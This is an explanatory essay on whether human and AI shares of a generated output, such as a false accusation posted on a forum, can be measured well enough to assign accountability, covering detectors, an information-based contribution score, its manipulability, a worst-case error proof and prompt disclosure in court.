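# Can human and AI contributions to an output be measured well enough to assign accountability?

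## What does measuring human contribution mean?

People now use language models in a great deal of writing, programming and image-making, and usually contribute to the result themselves. A person types an instruction, the model produces an output, the person may edit it, and someone shares it. People usually need to know who did what only when the output does harm. One seemingly natural approach is to hold each party accountable in proportion to its contribution. Being accountable means having to answer for the output and bear the consequences, and legal liability is one form of accountability.

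In *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024) argue on philosophical grounds that a collective creates each output. It includes users, developers, the people whose work went into the training data, and sometimes the AI system itself. They argue that credit and responsibility should follow the nature and significance of each contribution, but they do not give a method for calculating the shares. In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) propose a formula for text that gives the human contribution a score, usually between 0 and 1. We need to know what this score measures before we can judge whether it is accurate.

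### One post, made in two ways

Suppose this sentence appears on a neighbourhood forum: "Ida Brandt, who owns the bicycle shop on Mill Street, went to prison last year for selling stolen bikes." It is false, and Brandt has never faced a charge, but her customers stop coming.

In version A, the user typed the accusation into a chatbot in clumsy half-sentences and asked for cleaner wording, which the model supplied. In version B, the user typed one neutral line, "Write a sentence about Ida Brandt's bicycle shop on Mill Street", and the model invented the conviction. The resulting sentences were identical, and in both versions the user copied the sentence to the forum without checking it.

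Version B closely resembles a real case. *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint* (Davies, 2025) reported that a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" and it made up a story that he had murdered two of his sons. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, the story included a 21-year prison sentence, and Holmen asked the Norwegian data regulator to fine OpenAI.

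The user instructs the AI system, the provider is the company that makes or runs it, and the publisher is whoever puts the output before others. In the forum example, one person is both user and publisher. If the user works for a local newspaper and the newspaper prints the sentence, the newspaper is the publisher. If nobody posts anything and the chatbot displays the accusation to a customer who asked about the shop, the provider is the publisher, because it alone has put the words before anyone. Defamation law has its own test for who counts as a publisher, and Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, ranks applying that test to AI-generated statements among the most difficult questions in the area.

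### Four things a contribution can be

"Contribution" can mean causing the output, supplying its information, shaping its expression or controlling its release. How much the two users' contributions differ depends on which meaning is used.

| Meaning of contribution | The user in version A | The user in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the output | Necessary: without the prompt, no post | Necessary: without the prompt, no post |
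| Supplying its information | Supplied the accusation | Supplied a name and a shop |
| Shaping its expression | Some: a rough draft that the model reworded | Almost none |
| Controlling its release | Full | Full |

The first row is less simple than it looks. Khosrowi and colleagues test for causal relevance by asking what the output would have looked like without a given contribution. Without the user, neither version of the post would exist. Without the model, the user in A would probably have posted the same accusation in worse prose, while in B there would have been no accusation. They treat control separately, as how precisely and reliably a party can steer the result. Their example is an image generator, which starts from random noise, so one prompt can yield very different pictures. Chatbots usually have some randomness too. If both prompts were run again, version A's would almost certainly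 produce the accusation, but version B's may well produce praise for the shop's repairs, so the user in B caused something he had no real means of steering.

The two users differ most when contribution means information, which is the meaning Xie and colleagues set out to measure. They acknowledge that "human contribution" can have other meanings, and they warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality. Their paper opens with two extremes that are nearly the same as Brandt's two versions: a person who has a model polish a finished document, and a person who gets a long text from a short, uninformative prompt.

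The gap between the two versions is narrower when we measure expression, because the model wrote the final sentence in both. *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases* (He and Do) reports interviews with 12 people who build AI products for business. One described work in which "100% of the text is AI, but the thoughts are mine", and said this was hard to quantify. The user in version A could similarly say that the accusation was their idea, though the model wrote the text.

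Release is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the words. Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025), in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, argue that people who delegate drafting to a model move from planning, writing and reviewing to planning, delegating and reviewing, and become more like editors. For them, deciding to release the text may be their largest remaining task. Release is also what harmed Brandt, and a score computed from the prompt and the text doesn't account for it.

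The measured human share of a piece of work can depend heavily on what counts as a contribution. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 638 logs of people working with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. It used language models to label each move in a conversation, with labels that included shaping the goal and carrying it out. Across the four kinds of task, humans accounted for 75–89% of the goal-shaping and the models for 96–99% of the execution. The human share of the same conversations can therefore correctly be given as most of the work, if contribution means shaping the goal, or as a few per cent, if it means carrying it out.

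Whichever meaning is chosen, human and AI contributions can be hard to separate because they can depend on one another. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a set of considerations for AI-assisted research in information theory, raises this difficulty when it discusses whether authors should state a percentage split between human and machine. It favours describing roles instead. For example, a person reformulates a problem, which lets the model prove a lemma, which makes the rest of the person's proof possible. Harmful output can come about in the same way. Suppose a user tells the chatbot only that "there have been rumours" about Brandt's shop, and the model reports the rumours as a conviction. Each supplied part of the accusation, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them.

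### Credit, blame and liability

People also want to measure contribution for different purposes. One is to assign credit, which is recognition for having made something. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers about imagined writing partners. The credit respondents gave depended on the type and amount of contribution and on who took the initiative. Respondents also gave an AI partner less credit than a human colleague for equivalent contributions.

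People assign moral blame, the judgment that someone acted badly, even to things that cannot be sued. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans play juror in scenarios where generative AI had led to harm. The jurors divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the user, the company deploying the system and the system itself. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of its share moved to the user or the victim. Percentages that include an AI system should therefore be read with caution, because its share has to go to someone else, and not necessarily to the company behind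 the system.

Legal liability follows different rules from credit and blame. Under American defamation law, the person suing must prove that the statement was factual, false and defamatory, that it reached someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that harm followed (Bloomberg Government, *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*). None of these elements requires measuring what percentage of the statement the defendant wrote. But a lawyer named Meadows told The Daily Record (2025) that who counts as the legally responsible "speaker" may depend on the amount of human involvement. Meadows said that someone who lightly edits AI output is clearly a publisher, while a fully automated process is a harder case. The user in version B could deserve no credit and only modest blame for the sentence about Brandt, and still be liable for posting it.

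### The evidence, and who would like to bend it

Proposals for measuring contribution draw on several kinds of evidence. An analyst can compute a contribution score from the finished text. The user can disclose the prompts, and complete disclosure would immediately distinguish A from B in Brandt's case. Software can record drafts, edits and session logs during production. Copyright law also has tests for whether a person contributed enough to count as an author, which a court dealing with harm might consider borrowing.

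Another way to measure contribution is to ask the person who did the work. IBM has published a questionnaire, described in IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, that produces a standard attribution statement. It covers how much the human did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the work. IBM says the scheme runs on the honor system, but even honest people may misremember what they contributed. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. A week later, they tried to identify the source of each idea and each sentence. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence alone, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than for work done without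 AI. Participants also overestimated their own accuracy. A user questioned months after the post about Brandt could therefore give a sincere but wrong account of what the AI contributed.

A measurement is robust if it is still correct after ordinary handling, such as editing, copying, compression or the loss of some data. It is gameable if someone who stands to gain can move it in a chosen direction without changing what anybody contributed. He and Do describe a feature that is gameable and not robust. Some data tools mark AI-generated entries with a coloured tag, which disappears once a user edits the entry, even if the edit is a single punctuation mark. An honest correction therefore removes the tag, and a user who wants to hide the AI's contribution can remove it by adding a comma.

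Whether people want the human share to look large or small depends on what is at stake. Someone claiming copyright wants it to look large, as does a worker worried about their reputation. Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that hiding the AI's part becomes a reasonable response where disclosing it reduces professional credit. A user accused of harm wants the human share to look small. If Brandt sues, version B is the user's best story, whatever happened, and a user with a version A transcript could try to make it look like version B by deleting the first message before handing it over. The same person might claim the post as his own while readers admire it, then disown it when he faces legal action.

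A provider in Brandt's case would want the user's share to look large, which conflicts with the accused user's interest, and it may hold the only full logs. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. All six made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's norms, though users got no information about how the model works and no control over it. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* lists a similar defence, that generative AI programs only create drafts and do not publish, and notes that ChatGPT's users agree to "take ultimate responsibility for the content being published".

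To test whether their score could be manipulated, Xie and colleagues added instructions such as "Mimic human writing" to the prompt and checked whether the measured human share rose. This is the right test for a dispute over originality, but it offers little reassurance in a dispute over harm, where the user has an incentive to lower the score.

### What "well enough" could require

How good a measurement has to be depends on what it is used for. An attribution line under a company report only needs to be roughly right. Making someone pay Brandt damages requires a better measurement, and it seems reasonable to ask for at least the following.

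A measure of contribution should be correct in the individual case. A method can separate polished drafts from one-line prompts very well on average and still misjudge this user and this post, and the user is entitled to complain about that. A measure can also be correct only if there is a fact to get right, and Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, doubt that there always is one. They use the term "contribution dissolution" for work in which ideas form during the exchange with an AI agent, so no boundary ever existed between the person's part and the agent's, and a better log could not recover one. Versions A and B were designed to have a clear boundary, but the user with the rumours is probably closer to ordinary practice.

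A measure of human contribution should also give similar results when opposing sides apply it. Once money is at stake, each side will hire an expert, choose the software that suits it and select what to disclose. If the user's expert puts the human contribution at 0.2 and the provider's expert puts it at 0.8, and neither has made an error, the court has learned very little about who should pay.

The accused must also be able to challenge the measurement, which requires access to the evidence and the method, and a way to show that the method went wrong. Brandt's user could hardly contest a score that depended on instructions the provider hid from him or on logs that only the provider could read. Ye would add that winning such a challenge settles only part of the matter, since a trace can show where a judgment came from without showing who is responsible for the harm it did.

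## Can a finished text show how much of it is human?

The finished text is often the only evidence available to everyone in a dispute. Brandt can copy the post about her shop from the forum, but she can't read the user's chat or the provider's logs. If software could work out the human share from the post alone, she wouldn't need the chat or the logs.

Detection software first tried to answer a simpler question, whether a machine wrote a text. Several early detectors relied on predictability, because language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. But some people also write predictably. In *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of detection, Schnell (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. After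 ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now included AI contributions. Those detectors are now old, and Schnell also cites a team that built detectors for one standardised exam and separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly.

Readers may misinterpret even an accurate detector's score. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the fraction of sentences that look machine-made, or a rank within some reference collection. A yes-or-no answer wouldn't help Brandt either, because a model wrote the final sentence in both version A and version B, and a perfect detector would flag both. She needs to know how much the user contributed, which several research groups have tried to estimate from the text.

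### Grading mixed text

In *HACo-Det*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) labelled each word of a text as human or machine. They took 11,200 human texts (news, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles) and had language models paraphrase selected passages over several rounds. The paraphrased passages made up 36% of the average text. A word in these passages counted as the machine's unless it also appeared in the original passage.

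In *Beyond Binary*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead estimated one ratio for a whole text, the length of what the model wrote or edited divided by the total length. They also trained detectors to classify the model's role as none, sole writer, polisher of a human draft, or extender of a human opening. Because a polished draft has no separate machine passages to count, they measured how much its vocabulary differs from that of the original draft.

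In *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text*, Guo, Dou and colleagues (2025) measured human involvement by content. They gave ChatGPT a random number of sentences from a real computer-science abstract and had it write a new abstract from them. They scored human involvement from 0 to 1 by how much of the prompt's content reappeared in the new abstract, using a standard measure of similarity in meaning. They then trained a detector to estimate this score without seeing the prompt.

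These definitions would probably disagree about version A, where the model reworded the user's clumsy accusation. Cheng and colleagues' ratio would attribute much of the post to the model because the wording changed, while Guo and colleagues' label would show high human involvement because the user's accusation remains. Neither result would be wrong, so a court that asked for "the human share" would get a different answer depending on which measure was used.

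The table shows how accurate the three approaches were. F1 is a score from 0 to 1. False alarms and misses both lower it, so higher is better.

| Work | What the detector estimates | Text like its training text | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Whether each word is human or machine | F1 of 0.83 for the best trained detector; 0.46 on average for detectors that use word probabilities | The best detector had trouble with texts from a different revision process |
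| Cheng and colleagues | Which of four roles the model had | F1 above 0.99 for the three best detectors | F1 of 0.66–0.79 across theses, stories and essays; 0.50–0.61 on essays alone |
| Guo and colleagues | Human involvement, from 0 to 1 | Within 0.15 of the label for 98.3% of ChatGPT abstracts | Within 0.15 for 69.7% of Claude-3 abstracts |

The good results come from texts that resemble the training data. Someone judging a forum post can't assume that it does, without knowing which model the user chose, what he asked for or how he edited the reply. Length is also a problem, because the post about Brandt is only one sentence long. The texts in *HACo-Det* average nearly 4,000 words, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that the length of news articles contributed to their own high scores.

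A detector can also estimate the machine's share of a document fairly well without reliably identifying which words the machine wrote. In Su and colleagues' test, one simple detector based on word probabilities had an F1 of 0.48 on individual words, barely better than the 0.43 for random guessing. Yet its estimate of the machine's share was off by about 11 percentage points, in a test where that error ranged from under 2 points to 43 across all the detectors. Such an estimate might be good enough for a disclosure line under a report, but it is much less useful to Brandt, who needs to know where the words "went to prison" came from.

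The labels are also open to doubt. Guo and colleagues asked ten people to mark the human-contributed words in 55 texts and compared the results with their labels. The rank correlation was 0.52, or 0.64 after they removed outliers, where 1 would mean the texts fell in the same order by both measures. So the 98.3% accuracy in the table is measured against labels that only loosely match human judgment. Still, the graded approach improved on the older yes-or-no detectors. Guo and colleagues tested four of those on the same abstracts, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 72%, wherever they put the cutoff between human and machine.

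Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, object to a continuous scale, arguing that the degree of AI involvement is a property of the writing process that a detector's output doesn't directly recover. They instead use four classes: purely human, surface editing by AI, reorganisation by AI, and fully AI. They label each text by what they asked the model to do.

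Zhao and colleagues then ran the AI-involved texts through a paraphrasing model that changes wording and keeps meaning. A detector that had not been trained on such paraphrases began to confuse the two middle classes, and it could classify lightly edited text as purely human. Adding paraphrases to the training data made the detectors more robust. Zhao and colleagues kept each paraphrased text in its original class, even though a model had rewritten all of it, because they regard paraphrasing as a change to existing content. Someone else could reasonably classify these texts differently, and the texts alone can't show which classification is right.

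### Whose idea was it?

Brandt wants to know who came up with the conviction, which is probably more important to her complaint than who worded it. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) study this kind of question in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, using peer reviews of scientific papers. A reviewer may find a flaw and have a model phrase the criticism, or may let the model find the flaw too. Both reviews would contain AI-written sentences, but only the first would contain a human's insight.

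The researchers collected 12,660 human reviews of 4,057 papers, nearly all from before instruction-following chatbots became common. They had models reword some of the reviews, expand a few human criticisms into full reviews, and write others from the paper alone. For the reworded and expanded reviews, GPT-4o judged whether the point of each sentence came fully, partly or not at all from the human source. The test's correct answers therefore depend partly on another model's judgments.

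Their own detector had an F1 of 0.92–0.94 on the original sentences. But human insights were often in human wording, so a detector could do well by recognising style. To remove this shortcut, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the AI-written sentences as short, plain statements, and F1 fell to 0.66–0.68. Most of the other detectors they tried did worse.

A score of 0.66 on a three-way choice is well above chance, so some evidence of where an idea came from survives rewriting. Zou and colleagues found that 28.0% of human insights drew on knowledge from outside the paper, compared with 2.7% of AI insights. It's hard to see what would provide similar evidence in Brandt's case, because there is no paper to compare the post with, and a neighbour's false rumour looks much like a model's invention.

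The detector also relied heavily on the surrounding sentences. When the researchers replaced the sentences around a given sentence with ones of a different origin, taken from an unrelated review, F1 dropped from 0.92 to 0.32. This suggests that the detector could easily miss a single AI-invented claim, such as a false accusation, in an article that a person otherwise wrote.

### A score based on information

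Xie and colleagues instead use the prompt as well as the text. They reason that if a language model can predict most of the output from the prompt, most of the output's information was already in the prompt. They count whatever is still hard to predict from the prompt as the model's addition.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text *y* gives the probability of the whole text, *p*(*y*). Its surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability:

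I(*y*) = −log *p*(*y*)

Surprisal calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. An event with a probability of about 37% (1 divided by *e*, where *e* ≈ 2.718) has a surprisal of one nat, and each additional nat divides the probability by *e* again. Either outcome of a fair coin toss has a surprisal of about 0.69 nats. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

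The same model can also calculate the probability of the text given the prompt *x*, which yields a second surprisal, I(*y*|*x*) = −log *p*(*y*|*x*). The difference between the two is the amount of surprise that the prompt removes. Xie and colleagues call this difference the mutual information of prompt and output, and divide it by the total:

φ = [I(*y*) − I(*y*|*x*)] / I(*y*) = 1 − I(*y*|*x*) / I(*y*)

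If a text has 100 nats of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it, the prompt has removed 60 nats, so φ = 1 − 40/100 = 0.6. If the user pastes in a text and the model repeats it word for word, the surprisal with the prompt is close to zero and φ is close to 1. If the prompt leaves the surprisal unchanged, φ is 0, and if it makes the text less likely, φ is negative.

To test the score, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 items each from news, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts, and prompted a model with decreasing amounts of human input: the full text to polish, a summary, a title, and, except for poems, a subject of two to four words. The score fell at each step, as it should. When Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) repeated the test on 30 news items for *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, the average scores were 0.85 for polishing, 0.71 for a summary, 0.54 for a title and 0.49 for a subject, but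 all four scores were in the right order for only 23 of the 30 items.

Xie and colleagues also compared the score with human judgment. Annotators saw 1,500 pairs of examples, each with its prompt and output, and chose the one with more human contribution. The majority choice matched the score in 95.93% of pairs. However, the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements came from pairs with a gap below 0.2. The test shows that the score can rank clearly different cases, but not that a score of 0.6 means a person made 60% of the contribution. Dividing damages would require a score that measures each party's share.

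Attempts to inflate the score with instructions to mimic human writing or choose rarely used words hardly changed it. Ordinary changes of style, such as formal or informal news writing, also made little difference. The scores stayed in the same order when one model scored another model's output, which matters because many commercial chatbots don't release their probabilities.

Other settings did change the score. A longer article from the same title scored lower, and so did an output generated at a higher temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random. Xie and colleagues expected both results, because the model adds more of the information in these cases. The results are awkward for accountability, because a provider could raise or lower the measured share of all its users by changing a default setting, even if their prompts stayed the same.

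### When nobody has the prompt

Brandt has only the post, so she would need a version of the score that works without a prompt. Xie and colleagues offer one, which estimates the smallest human contribution that could plausibly have led to the text.

They reason that if a prompt produced the text, the text's surprisal given that prompt can't be very high, so they set a ceiling on the average per token. For Llama-3 the ceiling is 0.55 nats, derived from the model's responses to 2,500 real user prompts. Substituting this ceiling for the unknown surprisal gives an estimate of 1 − 0.55/*s*, where *s* is the text's average surprisal per token without any prompt. A text that averages one nat per token gets 0.45, and one that averages two nats gets about 0.73. The estimate agreed with the annotators in 92.87% of the same pairs.

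This estimate depends only on the words and the model that scores them. Versions A and B have the same words, so they must get the same estimate, even though only one user supplied the accusation. Xie and colleagues estimate only a minimum because, as they acknowledge, inputs with very different amounts of human contribution can lead to the same output. But a minimum doesn't much help someone who has to decide between A and B.

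### One text, two scores

On the prompt ladder, a person who supplies a summary instead of a title gives the model more information and also contributes more of the substance. Amin, Lu and Yin argue that such a test can't show whether the score measures the information or the substance. To find out, they changed the information and kept the substance the same.

They did this by adding meaningless strings that appear in both the prompt and the text. The strings are unrelated to the article's subject, so they add no event, claim or argument. They are almost impossible for a model to predict unless it has the prompt to copy them from.

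Amin and colleagues ran what they call a context-swap audit, scoring a finished article with such strings attached to it under three records of the prompt. One record included the matching strings, another left them out, and the third contained different strings of the same form. The article was identical each time, so any difference in the score had to come from the record. They used 300 news items and seven models from six families, with 3.8 billion to 753 billion parameters, and each model scored its own articles.

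Scores were 0.32 to 0.51 higher when the record included the matching strings than when it left them out. They were higher in all 2,100 combinations of model and article. With Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, the average rose from 0.17 to 0.68, so the same articles went from being scored as mostly machine to mostly human. Scores were also 0.16 to 0.29 higher with matching strings than with different strings of the same form, which shows that much of the gain came from exact copying.

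The gap was larger when the models wove the strings into the articles as they wrote them. Scores differed by 51 to 84 points depending on whether the recorded prompt included the strings. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same articles averaged 0.85 with the full prompt and 0.15 with only the visible request. Amin and colleagues found similar gaps on 200 scientific abstracts. The estimate that uses no prompt also failed. Because the strings are rare, adding them raised it from 0.36 to 0.68 on average for Llama-3.1-8B, with an increase for all 300 articles.

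A defender of the score could reply that the strings are information and that the person supplied them, and Amin and colleagues accept this. If contribution means every bit of information in the prompt, the score is correct. The disagreement is over whether this number should be called human contribution, given what people will want to use it for. Information theory measures how hard a message is to predict. It does not measure whether the message matters, which is nearly all a court would care about.

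An accused user could lower his score by disclosing less of the prompt. The provider, which has the complete record, could calculate a much higher score for the same post, and both calculations would be correct.

### Why a few strings count for so much

Amin and colleagues explain these results with a short piece of algebra. Divide a text into parts, such as sentences. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be the surprisal of each part without the prompt, given the text before it, and let T₁, T₂ and so on be the same quantities with the prompt. Surprisals add up, so the sum of the S values is I(*y*) and the sum of the T values is I(*y*|*x*). The score of the whole text is therefore

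φ = [(S₁ − T₁) + (S₂ − T₂) + …] / I(*y*)

Each part also has its own score, 1 − T/S. Multiplying this by the part's share of the total surprisal, S/I(*y*), gives (S − T)/I(*y*), the part's term in the sum above. The score of a text is thus the average of its parts' scores, weighted by their shares of the surprisal rather than by their length or importance.

Amin and colleagues give the example of an article with 400 nats of surprisal and a score of 0.40. Someone adds strings with another 100 nats, and the prompt makes them almost completely predictable, so their own score is 0.95. The article now has 80% of the surprisal and the strings have 20%:

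0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.32 + 0.19 = 0.51

The score has risen by 11 points, although the article hasn't changed. Fluent machine prose has a surprisal of about one nat per token, while random characters have several, so a few random strings can make up a large share of a text's total surprisal. Amin and colleagues estimate that eight short strings accounted for about half of the surprisal in a 200-word article.

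The formula also predicts when the trick fails. Adding a part pulls the average towards that part's score, so it can't raise the score of a text that already scores as high. In the test with Llama-3.1-8B, the strings raised the scores of articles written from a title or subject by about 14 points but didn't raise those of polished human drafts.

This matters even when no one adds strange strings, because names and addresses are also hard to guess and easy to copy. To use invented numbers, suppose that in the sentence about Brandt, her name, the shop and the street account for 45 nats and the story of the conviction for 35. In version B, the prompt mentions the name, the shop and the street, which reduces the 45 nats to 5, but it gives no hint of the conviction, so those 35 nats remain. The score is 1 − 40/80 = 0.5, and the user appears to have contributed half of a defamatory sentence by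 saying whom it should be about. In version A, the prompt also contains the accusation. If that reduces the 35 nats to 10, the score is 1 − 15/80, or about 0.81.

The scores at least rank the two versions correctly. But if Brandt's shop had a rarer name that added another 20 nats, all explained by the prompt, the user's score in version B would rise to 0.6, even though he would be no more to blame for the invented conviction.

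Amin and colleagues recommend publishing the score of each part along with the total, which would help here. The accusation on its own scores 0 in version B and about 0.71 in version A, which is much closer to what Brandt wants to know. But the scores don't show which part matters, so someone still has to decide that it is the accusation. Ignoring names, numbers and rare strings wouldn't solve the problem either, because a name or measurement is sometimes the most important thing a person contributed.

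### What no method can recover

A better score might avoid all of these faults. But Amin and colleagues also prove a limit on any method that uses only the transcript (the recorded prompts and replies, plus the final text), however good its language model. The limit arises because two different production histories can leave the same transcript.

Let *c*₁ be the true human contribution in the first history and *c*₂ the true contribution in the second. The proof takes four steps.

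1. The method receives the same transcript in both cases, so it must give the same answer, *f*.
2. Its error is |*f* − *c*₁| if the first history is the real one, and |*f* − *c*₂| if the second is.
3. Going from *c*₁ to *c*₂ by way of *f* can't be shorter than going directly, so |*f* − *c*₁| + |*f* − *c*₂| ≥ |*c*₁ − *c*₂|.
4. If both errors were smaller than half of |*c*₁ − *c*₂|, their sum would be too small. At least one of them is therefore |*c*₁ − *c*₂|/2 or more.

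A method minimizes its worst-case error by answering with the midpoint, which is wrong by half the difference in both cases. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the same argument applies to average errors.

For the post about Brandt, we can define the user's contribution as the share of the accusation that the user supplied. That share is 1 in version A and 0 in version B, but a method that uses only the post must give both users the same score. A score of 1 is right for the user in A and completely wrong for the user in B, and a score of 0 reverses the errors. A score of 0.5 limits the largest possible error, but it would divide responsibility for the accusation equally between user and model, which is wrong in both versions.

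Complete transcripts would distinguish A from B because the prompts differ. But if the user in A deletes the message with his accusation and keeps only a neutral one like B's, any estimate could again be wrong by at least one half. The same problem arises if the accusation he pasted in came from another model, because the transcript would show it as his. In that case, the more he appears to have contributed, the larger the possible error. If his true contribution could be either 0.9 or 0, any estimate is wrong by at least 0.45 in one of the two cases.

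The proof is simple, but how much it matters depends on whether the second history could realistically have happened. Evidence from outside the transcript, such as an edit history, can reduce the error by ruling out a history. A more powerful model can't do this because it only learns which histories are common.

### Being right on average

The best reply to the proof is that knowing which histories are common can make estimates useful. Amin and colleagues say that the limit concerns the worst case and that estimates can be accurate on average where people's working habits are stable. If nearly everyone who publishes a certain kind of text writes a draft and has a model polish it, a method that assumes this will usually be right. That could be enough for a publisher who wants to know how much AI its contributors use.

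Their experiments cover only English news and scientific abstracts, and each model scored its own output, which may have made the scores unusually sensitive to exact strings. An attentive reader would also notice the strings. When the researchers tried subtler changes with one model, such as requiring a couple of unusual words, the score rose by about 3 points or not at all. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the score measures something other than contribution, but weaker evidence that people could manipulate it without anyone noticing.

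But average accuracy also has a limit. Schnell considers a detector that uses the exact probabilities of a human and an AI producing each possible text, and that receives equal numbers of texts from both. It will still make mistakes on texts that either could have written. Its lowest possible error rate is half the overlap between the two distributions, so with an overlap of 20%, it misclassifies at least 10% of texts. A longer text may contain more evidence and reduce the overlap, but a one-sentence post contains little evidence.

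The chance that a detector's flag is right also depends on how common AI text is. Schnell imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it flags 4,750 of them and 250 human essays, so a flag is right 95% of the time. If only 1% are AI-generated, the same detector flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so a flag is right about 16% of the time.

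A graded method has the same weakness when it relies on what is typical. Suppose the user supplied the accusation in 95 of every 100 disputes over posts like Brandt's. A method that always attributes the accusation to the user would be right 95% of the time without reading any of the posts. It would be wrong about all five users whose chatbot made up the accusation, who have the most reason to ask for a measurement.

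## Does disclosing the prompt show who is responsible?

Users whose chatbot invented the accusation against Brandt can respond to a wrong estimate by showing what they typed. A genuine and complete transcript would settle who supplied the accusation. But "disclosure" can mean anything from one line under an article to the provider's full record of a session, and the most common kinds would do little to help Brandt.

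### From a label to a log

The simplest disclosure is a statement that AI was used. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) calls such statements "often true but weak" because they cover everything from a grammar check to the argument itself. Both users could truthfully add one to the post about Brandt.

A structured statement gives more detail. One example is IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit, a questionnaire whose standard statements resemble Creative Commons licences, which tell others how they may use a work. Xexéo proposes describing a text by its form, generation and evaluation, with intent, control and traceability as optional additions. These are separate headings because each can vary independently. For example, a person may thoroughly review a passage that a model wrote, while a passage with a complete record may not have been properly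 reviewed. The scheme can also be applied to single paragraphs, which is useful when a long article is accurate except for one false claim.

The user can also hand over the transcript, or the provider can produce its own logs of the session.

| What is disclosed | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that AI was used | AI was used | AI was used |
| An honest structured statement | The user supplied the claim, the AI reworded it, and nobody checked it | The AI wrote the sentence from a name and a shop, and nobody checked it |
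| The full transcript | The accusation, in the user's clumsy wording | One neutral line, then the accusation in the model's reply |
| The provider's logs | The transcript, and possibly the account, the time, the model version and any hidden instructions | The same kinds of information |

An honest structured statement would be enough to tell the two versions apart, but the user writes it himself, and it concerns the facts he and Brandt would dispute. One of IBM's questions is who reviewed and approved the work. In both versions, the truthful answer is that nobody checked whether the accusation was true, and few people would volunteer that under a post.

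The user also has to decide whether to disclose anything before he knows whether the output will do harm. Xexéo cites Resnik and Hosseini's view that disclosure should be mandatory only in some cases, depending on whether the AI use is intentional, significant and relevant to judging the work. That seems sensible for research papers, but the user in version A, who only wanted better wording, could reasonably conclude he had nothing to disclose.

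Academic publishing has gone further with disclosure than most fields, but it doesn't use disclosure to divide responsibility. According to Xexéo, the engineering society IEEE tells authors to name the AI system, identify the sections it contributed to and explain how much they used it. Brazil's national research council, CNPq, requires researchers to declare the tool and its purpose. But publishers and funders generally agree that human authors remain responsible for the content, and CNPq's policy explicitly includes inaccuracies the tool generated. A researcher who discloses that a chatbot invented a citation is still responsible for it. Likewise, the user in version B could prove that the model made up the conviction and still be responsible for posting it.

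### Fifteen minutes in Genoa

An Italian court had to decide what a record of someone's prompts proves. A French rights-management company and two creators, one in Indonesia and one in Brazil, asked the Court of Genoa to stop the sale of trading cards, stickers and figures based on "Italian Brainrot", a set of AI-generated meme creatures with mock-Italian names. The judge refused on 6 November 2026. The newsletter article *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) describes the evidence, relying largely on the news site PPC Land's reading of the order.

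The main evidence was a reconstruction of the ChatGPT session used to develop the lead character. Over about 14 minutes, the creator entered six prompts, plus a seventh whose result they discarded. The judge accepted that the session could have some circumstantial value, but didn't think it showed the authorial work that the law requires. Italy amended its copyright law in 2025 to protect works made with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work. The claimants had also filed an unsigned list of characters and an account of their creative process that they couldn't prove. The judge ordered them to pay about €8,059 of the other side's legal fees. The ruling is interim, and the claimants have kept an unfair-competition claim for a full trial.

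Coraggio (2026) concludes in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI* that creators now need to be able to prove that they are the authors. That is good advice, but better record-keeping might not have won this case. A prompt log can fail as evidence because it isn't genuine or because it doesn't show what its owner needs to prove. The reported reasoning suggests that the second problem was at least as serious as the first, since even a fully authenticated log would presumably have contained the same six prompts.

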